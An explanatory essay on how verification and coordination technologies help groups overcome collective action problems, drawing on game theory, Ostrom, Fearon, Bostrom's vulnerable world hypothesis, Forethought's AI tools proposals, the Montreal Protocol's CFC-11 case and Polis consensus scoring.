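# Technologies for verification, coordination and trust, and how they help societies choose good collective actions

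## Why groups fail to take actions that would benefit them all

In a collective action problem, each party acts on its own incentives, and the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. For example, fishing fleets deplete a fishery that could have supported them indefinitely, or two rival countries spend heavily on weapons and end up no safer. This can happen without anyone being stupid or malicious, and often everyone involved can see the better outcome.

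Technologies for verification, coordination and trust help groups take actions that would benefit all their members. They range from accurate scales and water meters to reconnaissance satellites, cryptographic proofs and AI systems that assist negotiators. How much a tool can help depends on what is stopping the group. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides three simple models of these obstacles.

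### Three games

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with its payoffs a hundred times in a row. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. The version below replaces the prisoners with A and B, two parties to an agreement. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

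| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| A cheats | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by complying and 7 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 3 by cheating. A gets 3 more by cheating in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 3 each, when they could have gotten 4 each by both complying.

Changing the 7 to a 3 turns the problem into an assurance game, which many writers call the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and neither gains by deserting a partner who turns up. Hunting the stag yields 4 if the other hunter joins and 0 if not, while hunting a hare yields 3 either way.

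| | B joins | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A plays safe | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither party wants to leave if both join, or to join alone if both play safe. Which outcome they get depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will join with probability p, joining is worth 4p on average. Playing safe is worth 3, so A joins only if p is at least 75%. A party that is 70% sure its partner will join therefore plays safe, even if it would much rather cooperate.

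In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) remarks that communication would seem to resolve a stag hunt easily, and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem. This is plausible for two parties but less so for a larger group. If the hunt needs eleven people and fails when any one is absent, each hunter must be 75% confident that all ten others will come. If the others decide independently, this requires about 97% confidence in each of them.

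The public goods problem usually involves many parties. A public good is something that people can't be stopped from enjoying if they don't pay, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Examples in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), include national defence, knowledge and weather forecasts. Suppose ten households live on an unlit street. Each can put $10 towards street lamps, and every $10 buys light worth $30 in total, or $3 to each household. The table shows one household's net gain.

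| | No others pay | Four others pay | All nine others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household pays | −$7 | $5 | $20 |
| Household does not pay | $0 | $12 | $27 |

In every column, the household is $7 better off not paying. Yet if all ten households pay, each comes out $20 ahead, and if none do, the street stays dark. This is both a prisoner's dilemma with ten players and a free rider problem, though *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the two do not always occur together. Someone may avoid paying for a police service that millions fund, but still join a local patrol if there are no police at all. That person is tempted not to contribute, but whether contributing is their best choice depends on what others do.

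In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people in large groups mostly would not act to further a common interest, although many economists had assumed they would. If the members are identical, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million. With two households on the street, a $10 payment returns $15 to the household that makes it, so either would pay alone. The return falls to $3 with ten households and to three thousandths of a cent with a million.

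*Collective action* (Olson, 2008) gives two conditions, either of which can enable a group to act in its common interest. The group may be small enough for its members to notice and bargain with one another, or it may have "selective incentives", meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a particular member contributed. For example, unions often made membership a condition of the job, and farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives paid to members. Consumers have mostly had no such incentives, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly in their interest.

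David Hume had made much the same observation around 1740, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows what the other is thinking and knows that the project will fail if he drops out. A thousand neighbours cannot, because they struggle to agree on such a complicated plan and struggle even more to carry it out while each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

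### What it takes to make cheating unprofitable

Penalties can change the sums in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an inspector catches a given cheat with some probability and then imposes a fine. A party that cares about its average payoff will comply when

detection chance × penalty ≥ gain from cheating.

In the first table, the gain from cheating is 3. With a penalty of 10, the chance of detection has to be at least 30% to cancel that gain. At 40%, the expected penalty is 4, and complying is the better choice whatever the other side does. Cheating on a compliant partner is then worth 7 − 4 = 3 on average, less than the 4 from complying. Cheating on another cheater is worth 3 − 4 = −1, less than the 0 from complying.

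A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. A penalty of 30 needs only a 10% chance of detection to deter cheating, while a penalty of 4 needs 75%. Better detection can make up for a lighter penalty only to a point, because if the penalty is below 3, a cheat gains more than they lose even when detection is certain.

Between states there is usually no inspector who can fine anyone, and the main penalty is that the agreement ends. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma repeated over time. A cheat collects the extra payoff until the other side notices, and after that neither side ever cooperates again. What counts in this model is the delay before detection. Write r for the yearly rate at which the parties discount the future. With the payoffs in the first table, Fearon's condition for an agreement to hold becomes

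r × delay ≤ ln((7 − 3) / (7 − 4)) ≈ 0.29.

Each side gets a payoff of 7 from cheating on a compliant partner, 4 from cooperating, and 3 once cooperation has broken down. If the parties discount the future at 10% a year, the deal can hold even when cheating goes undetected for nearly three years. At 50% a year, it holds only if they detect cheating within about seven months.

### Monitoring without a state

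For a long time, many scholars assumed that a government had to do the detecting. Ostrom spent decades studying people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. These resources resemble public goods in that it is hard to keep anyone out, but what one user takes is gone for the others. The usual prediction was that users would ruin them. Ostrom objected that the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because investigators keep them apart, whereas fishers can talk to each other and make rules.

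Ostrom first looked for specific rules that separated successful systems from failed ones, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The long-lived systems did share broader features. Monitors watched both the resource and its users, and were either users themselves or accountable to them. Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders. Ostrom's team found no community that relied on the permanent retaliation in Fearon's model. This weakens the model only slightly, since Fearon chose that punishment for convenience and no substantive result depends on it, but it suggests that working systems forgive a first offence.

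Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* reports a study of 178 groups of forest users. Groups that monitored more had denser forest in a forester's judgement, even after the researchers controlled for formal organisation, dependence on the forest and social ties among the users. This is a correlation, and people may guard a forest more carefully when more of it is left.

Experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect. In one set of experiments, groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as the group overused it. A group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and groups that could not communicate put in even more. Joint earnings rose substantially when subjects could talk face to face between rounds, even though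 their promises were not binding. Subjects who could fine one another but not talk used fines too much and lost much of what they had gained. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible maximum after subtracting the cost of the fines.

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a related game with villagers who depended on local resources. They let people talk to each other in five villages, and in five others they imposed the ideal limit on harvesting, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who had talked. At that inspection rate, a penalty has to be sixteen times the gain from cheating to deter it, so weak deterrence might explain the result. Ostrom instead connects it with other studies in which outside regulation crowded out voluntary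 restraint.

Ostrom acknowledges that many groups still fail. The pessimistic forecast is roughly right when people do not know one another and cannot communicate. Many of the successes also involve small or medium-sized resources, which are quite different from a treaty among rival states.

### Four points of failure

A group can fail to act together for several reasons, and excellent monitoring does not remove all of them. Its members may disagree about what to do, or share an aim but never agree on a bargain. They may strike a bargain but have no way to observe whether others keep it. Even if they can observe everything, they may be unable to make promises binding.

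Groups can disagree about facts as well as aims. Hume's thousand neighbours might all want the meadow drained but disagree about where the ditch should run, or whether a ditch would work. New technologies make disagreements about facts worse. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that when a technology is new, states are uncertain about its effects and only a few can use it, so they tend to settle for declarations and guidelines. By the time the uncertainty has faded, Rabitz argues, industries and institutions have grown up around the technology and the early rules, which makes it hard to change course. Rabitz's examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology.

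Fearon's work on war is about the search for a bargain. Suppose two states can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a share a of the prize and B a share b, both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Such a range exists as long as fighting costs something and the prize is divisible.

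States sometimes fail to reach a peaceful deal that both would prefer to war because each has private information about its own strength and resolve. Suppose two states are disputing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each will insist on at least $80, and no division will satisfy them. They could resolve this by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff for a better deal, or to hide its strength and keep the advantage of surprise. James Fearon's example is the war that began in 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they believed that Japan would not dare attack. Japanese commanders had a better idea of how good their army was, but Russia had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they meant to win would have made winning less likely. Similar incentives can keep ordinary negotiators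 from the efficient deals that the economist Ronald Coase expected of costless bargaining.

Parties with nothing to hide can also struggle to reach an agreement, because there are nearly always several ways to write a treaty and each side prefers a different one. In Fearon's 1998 model, the more the parties care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the more they stand to gain by holding out for better terms, which can delay the deal.

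When nobody can observe compliance, the problem is one of monitoring, which means gathering information about what a party does, and verification, which means using that and other evidence to judge whether the party is keeping to an agreed rule. If states expect that a deal would be impossible to check or enforce, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the historical record may not show the agreements that poor monitoring prevented. Fearon mentions that satellites made it possible to monitor arms, which made previously impractical arms treaties feasible. Monitoring can also create an obstacle, since models of arms control allow for inspections that expose military secrets.

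The last failure can occur even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Similarly, a rising power may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it can't bind itself to keep offering them once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considered disputes over things that are hard to divide, such as a throne, but doubted that they explain much. Powell (2006) concluded that these are commitment problems too. Rival claimants could draw lots, for instance,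 if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

### Governance-enabling technologies and direct solutions

A governance-enabling technology helps a group decide on, agree to, check or enforce any collective action. A direct solution is a technology that reduces one particular harm. Standard weights and measures are a governance-enabling technology. They let a buyer and a seller who distrust each other agree on a quantity of grain and check it, and they work equally well for taxes, rations and rents. A vaccine is a direct solution because it protects against a particular disease.

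Both kinds can also apply to the same problem. Suppose the farms around a village are drawing too much water from a shared well. Drip irrigation is a direct solution, since it cuts the amount of water a field needs. A water meter helps only indirectly. It lets the village ration water, charge for it or restrict it in a drought, and check that each farm is following whichever rule the village picked. The meter will not help much if the villagers cannot agree on who should get the water, or if nobody is willing to fine the largest farm for breaking the rule.

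## The argument that governance tools can matter more than direct solutions

A village that can afford either drip irrigation or water meters, but not both, has to weigh a fairly predictable saving of water against a tool that depends on agreement but could also help with next year's drought or a dispute with the village downstream. The case for favouring the meters, and governance-enabling technologies in general, rests on three premises:

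1. One governance tool can help with many problems, including problems that nobody has foreseen.
2. Remedies for serious problems often exist but go unused, because the parties cannot agree to use them or do not trust one another to keep the agreement.
3. When technology is changing fast, small differences in timing matter a lot, so a tool that is ready just before a crisis can be worth far more than the same tool just after it.

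If all three premises are true, people can sometimes prevent more harm by working on governance tools than by putting the same effort into solving one problem directly. How often this happens depends on how many problems a tool helps with and how much it helps, and the premises do not establish either.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an ambitious version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

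An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make such a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Any science student could then have destroyed a city. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and confiscating all the world's glass would have been impractical.

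The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Global governance is too limited to reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. And people have diverse motives, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

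Bostrom considers several narrower defences and finds that none works in general. Secrecy only delays the danger, because someone else will eventually make the same discovery. Restricting materials fails if they are already widely available. Changing people's motives would also help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in many of the worst cases a handful of remaining attackers would be enough. That leaves better policing and better global governance, which together would protect against most of the dangers Bostrom can think of, though he acknowledges that both could also serve oppressive regimes.

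Bostrom's main evidence that known remedies go unused is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a danger. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom also doubts that governments can wait for a threat to appear before they prepare for it. Negotiating a treaty and setting up the institutions to run it can take decades, while a new biological technique might give only days of warning.

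The argument supports some governance tools much more than others. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million could plausibly be willing to use an easily made weapon and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000 attackers. A system that stopped 90% of them would still leave 800, so policing would have to be almost perfect. Modest improvements in governance tools are more useful against dangers from states, because there are far fewer states and many would prefer a deal to a catastrophe.

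Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson was more doubtful in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom wrote almost nothing in his paper about the downsides of stronger governance because he considered them well known. Hanson objected that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future should also look for unfamiliar harms. He had also never seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage over time. The researcher Anders Sandberg had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend of this kind. An AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

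The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which could come true through a single discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy predicted the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Data on earlier explosives would not have changed his mind.

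Hanson's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that extreme scenarios may be a poor basis for policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. There is no obvious way to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that better governance would have prevented against an unlikely one that governance would cause, such as a permanent world tyranny. Hanson still concludes that improving the capacity to govern should be a priority, so that societies can get the benefits without the harms. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore mainly about how much power to build with better tools, and less about whether the tools are valuable.

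### Speeding up useful AI applications

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a more practical case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin. The two researchers think that rapid AI progress is the greatest source of such risk today, but that some AI applications could reduce it. They pick out three clusters:

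- Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and decide what to do. Examples include forecasting systems and automated fact-checking.
- Coordination-enabling applications help groups find agreements and keep them. Examples include automated negotiation and treaty verification, perhaps with AI inspectors that would not leak secrets.
- Risk-targeted applications address a particular danger. Examples include automated research on AI safety, better information security and systems that watch for new pathogens.

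Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up all three clusters, including the risk-targeted applications, which are mostly direct solutions. They therefore do not always rank governance tools first. They see the clusters as successive steps, since people have to identify a challenge, coordinate on a strategy and then carry it out.

Their argument depends heavily on timing. Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 24 months and a tool that protects against it in 26. Speeding up the tool by three months would make it available a month before the capability instead of two months after. Forethought expects that companies will eventually build most valuable applications anyway, so extra work might bring one forward by weeks or months, or perhaps years if there is little money in building it. But if AI is improving quickly, a few months could change which capability comes first.

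*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) points out two ways that work on such tools can be wasted. Newer AI models can make a specialised tool obsolete before anyone has used it, and charitable spending may only replace what companies would have spent. The paper suggests working on applications that the market neglects, or on things that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets.

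They conclude that around 30% of people who work on existential risk should focus on speeding up such applications now, and that this could easily rise to more than half. The figure is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. Their reasons are that AI will do a growing share of all important work, that few people are yet trying to steer it towards these uses, and that many people can build tools in parallel, whereas political work often means competing for influence over a few decisions. They want the 30% to work on all three clusters, so the figure does not show how much effort they think governance tools alone deserve.

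*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and suggests that improving society's reasoning and coordination could be a higher priority than technical work on making AI systems safe. It argues that hardly anyone wants the world to end, so if humanity destroys itself, it will be because people failed to see the danger or failed to act together. One reader replied that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to produce unprecedented coordination and sensible decisions, but that it made things both better and worse. The author agreed that current AI models would probably do the same by default, but was more hopeful this time, partly because helping a small number of powerful decision-makers may be enough.

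These proposals are part of a wider set of ideas about the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which puts more emphasis on getting markets to favour protective technology. Nielsen notes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to do this, given that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their proposal as defensive acceleration applied to AI, and as the half of differential technological development that speeds things up. They prefer that half because slowing a technology down creates opponents and usually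 requires everyone's consent, while anyone can build a useful tool. Both principles cover vaccines as well as treaty verification, so someone can accept either without thinking that governance tools matter more than direct solutions.

### When the argument holds

Suppose a society faces five separate risks. Each risk has a remedy with a 90% chance of working if people use it, but there is only a 30% chance that the parties will agree to use it and keep the agreement. The chance of averting each risk is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the society can expect to avert 5 × 0.27 = 1.35 of the five.

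| Change | Chance of averting each risk | Expected number averted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% for all five | 1.35 | – |
| One remedy becomes certain to work | 30% for one, 27% for four | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Chance of agreement rises to 40% for all five | 36% for all five | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| One remedy becomes so cheap that everyone adopts it unprompted | 90% for one, 27% for four | 1.98 | 0.63 |

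Perfecting one remedy achieves little, because the parties still won't use it 70% of the time. A governance tool that raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points does 15 times as much good, partly because it helps with five risks at once and partly because the parties are less likely to agree on a remedy than the remedy is to work. For a single risk, ten more points of agreement raise the chance of solving it by 9 percentage points, while ten more points of reliability raise it by only 3.

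However, a remedy that everyone adopts unprompted beats both, because it makes agreement unnecessary. Let g be the chance of agreement, n the number of risks that a governance tool helps with, and Δg the amount by which it raises g. If w is the chance that a remedy works, the tool adds n × w × Δg, and a remedy that needs no agreement adds w × (1 − g). The tool does more good only if

n × Δg > 1 − g.

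In the example, 1 − g is 0.7. A tool that raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points must therefore help with at least eight risks to matter more than a direct solution, and a tool that helps with five must raise it by more than 14 points. The argument for governance tools holds when lack of agreement is the main obstacle, one tool can make agreement more likely on many problems, and similar effort would not produce a remedy that people adopt without agreement.

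Such remedies are hard to find, which helps the case for governance tools. If a research programme has only an even chance of finding one, its expected gain drops from 0.63 to about 0.32, which is less than the governance tool's 0.45. But governance tools can also fail. If the tool also has only an even chance of working, its expected gain drops to about 0.23, and the cheap remedy again has the higher expected gain.

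The ranking also changes if each risk is existential, so that the society must avert all five to survive. If the risks are independent, the chance of averting all five starts at 0.27⁵, or about 0.14%. The cheap remedy raises it to 0.48% and the governance tool to 0.60%. Solving one problem completely is less useful when any of the other four could still be fatal, which may be one reason people who worry about existential risk find the argument appealing.

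People who think about AI disagree about which row of the table applies to it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that better coordination might be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers the opposite possibility, that AI could give defenders enough of an advantage to make the world less dependent on difficult global measures such as a pause in AI development. It also gives a reason to doubt this, since a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one.

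### The ozone layer

The effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, is a good test because it used both a direct solution and governance tools. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. A country that makes CFCs gets all of the profit but suffers only a small part of the damage. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* reports that the protocol took effect in 1989 and led to the phase-out of industrial CFC production by 2010.

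Substitute chemicals were the direct solution. Manufacturers moved from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. This made it affordable to give up CFCs. But countries still had a reason to stay out of the treaty and sell CFCs to everyone else, so the treaty also barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer customers and suppliers. These trade restrictions made the problem less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others do.

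The treaty requires countries to report their own CFC production, and by 2010 they were reporting that it had ended. Scientists could check this because two networks measure CFCs in the air at 13 remote sites. Sunlight breaks down CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, so if its concentration falls more slowly than that, there must still be emissions. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking some CFC-11, but with no new production the decline should have sped up. Instead, it slowed from about 2013, and in 2018 scientists reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 in breach of the treaty.

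Researchers combined measurements from stations in eastern Asia with wind data and traced part of the pollution to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei in eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, separately exposed large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of polyurethane foam (EIA, 2021). Emissions of two related chemicals also rose and fell in eastern China. Factories make CFC-11 from one of them, carbon tetrachloride, and usually produce the other, CFC-12, alongside it. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, took this as a sign of new production and not just leaks from old products.

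The table gives CFC-11 emissions in thousands of tonnes a year. The global figures come from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021), and the figures for eastern China come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

| | Before the rise (2008–2012) | Peak years (from 2014) | 2019 |
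|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 69 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but much of the uncertainty is about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air, which affects every year in a similar way. The changes are therefore clearer than the levels, with a rise of 13 ± 7 followed by a fall of 17 ± 7. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres, which widens when northern countries emit more, also shrank from 2.9 parts per trillion in 2014–2017 to 2.1 in 2019.

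Detection probably helped to bring emissions down. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement, and Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere is the likely cause of the fall. The pandemic cannot have caused it, because emissions were back to their earlier level before the end of 2019. However, production in eastern China seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, so some of the fall may have come before scientists made their findings public. Chinese inspectors also found much less production than the air measurements implied.

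The violation went on for about five years before anyone reported it. By 2020, unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and other products, which will leak out for decades. Still, Montzka and colleagues expect this to add less than 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere if the reductions last. An earlier study projected an extra 300 parts per trillion by 2100 if new production kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence that China's phase-out of CFC-12 has been successful.

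The case fits the condition from the worked example fairly well. Foam makers would presumably not have gone back to CFC-11 years after the ban if the substitutes had been so cheap that everyone preferred them. But the treaty would have been much harder to agree on without substitutes. The governance tools and the substitutes multiplied each other's effects, so the tools do not deserve all the credit.

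The treaty has also helped with a problem its founders did not have in mind. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so a direct solution to one problem contributed to another. Governments already had an institution they could use to respond, and in 2016 they extended the treaty to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

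Air measurements have also revealed problems that no rule covers. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* reports that China's emissions of dichloromethane, an unregulated chemical, grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global emissions stay at their 2019 level, they could delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by around five years. Measurement alone does not reduce these emissions, because there is no agreement to enforce.

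The monitoring network also has gaps. Researchers never identified the regions behind the remaining share of the CFC-11 emissions. Global emissions of another controlled chemical, HCFC-141b, rose between 2017 and 2021, although countries reported making and using less of it for purposes that release it into the air. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* could not locate the source of the rise, because the regions that were monitored well enough accounted for only about 30% of emissions. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The size of the ozone hole is a poor substitute for this monitoring because it changes with the weather from year to year. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade,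 even though the long-term recovery remained on track (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

### Political will

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that political will is what's lacking. On this view, governments will find a way to check compliance if they want to solve a problem, and will otherwise ignore even the best tools. Nuclear disarmament seems to fit this view, because leaders kept most of the weapons for decades even though the danger was obvious.

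The worked example can include this objection. Suppose there is a 40% chance that leaders would want a deal if they could be sure that others would comply, and a 75% chance that they can be sure. Multiplying the two gives the 30% chance of agreement in the example. Even perfect verification would raise it only to 40%, the improvement shown in the table. If leaders could already be sure of compliance but wanted a deal only 30% of the time, better verification would not raise the chance of agreement.

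The best reply is that political will can depend on verification. Forethought points out that in some cases every decision-maker would be happy with an agreement if they could trust the others to follow it. A party in a stag hunt may likewise stay out only because it doubts its partner, which can look like a lack of political will. Verification can therefore change what leaders are willing to sign without changing their goals, but it cannot do this when their goals conflict. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* gives the example of people who would accept a substantial risk from AI if faster research might produce medical treatments in time to save their families. They could still vote against a slowdown even if they trusted the inspectors completely.

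Political will can also appear suddenly. In Bostrom's story about easily made atomic bombs, the public supports drastic measures after a few cities are destroyed, but a reliable monitoring system takes years to build. Leaders may briefly be willing to sign almost any agreement after a disaster, but only the agreements that existing tools can support would be useful. This is a reason to build verification tools even when nobody seems willing to use them, though doing so is a gamble because the will may never come.

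Both situations occur in the ozone case. China had already accepted the ban on CFC-11, so evidence of a violation was probably enough to prompt tougher enforcement. The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that the researchers now project 3.6%, which could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Better measurements revealed the mistake, but governments will have to agree to change the rule.

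## Finding what a large group can agree on

Talking raised earnings in Ostrom's groups of eight, but it does not scale well. If a thousand people each speak for two minutes, the meeting lasts more than 33 hours. Large groups usually vote or fill in surveys instead, so someone else writes the options, and a simple count favours the largest faction. A proposal can win with 55% of the vote even if everyone else detests it, which is a poor basis for an agreement that the losing side will have to help carry out.

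Software can let people write the options themselves and then rank them by how much support they have across opposed groups, rather than by total support. This is called bridging, and two widely used systems, Polis and Community Notes, do it by analysing votes. Newer systems use AI to write statements that a group might accept.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source website for collecting opinions. An organiser poses a question and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but they cannot reply to anyone, which leaves little room for quarrels. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software then does:

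1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using a standard method that finds the directions in which votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
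3. It sorts the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.
4. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies these shares to get the statement's score.

The estimated share is (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so it is one half before anyone votes. With many votes, the added 1 and 2 hardly change the estimate. Suppose a town is arguing about traffic and Polis finds two groups of equal size.

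| Statement | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the town centre | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| Close the market street on Sundays | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 |

The ban has more total support, but the Sunday closure wins easily. Multiplication also gives every group a near-veto. If four groups support a statement unanimously and only 5% of a fifth group agrees, the score is 0.05, however small the fifth group is. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes this as a deliberate protection against the tyranny of the majority.

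*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead scores a statement by its support in whichever group likes it least. This usually gives a similar ranking to multiplying the groups' shares of support, but multiplication lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in another. For example, a statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other beats one with 60% in both if the shares are multiplied (0.45 to 0.36), but loses if only the lowest share counts.

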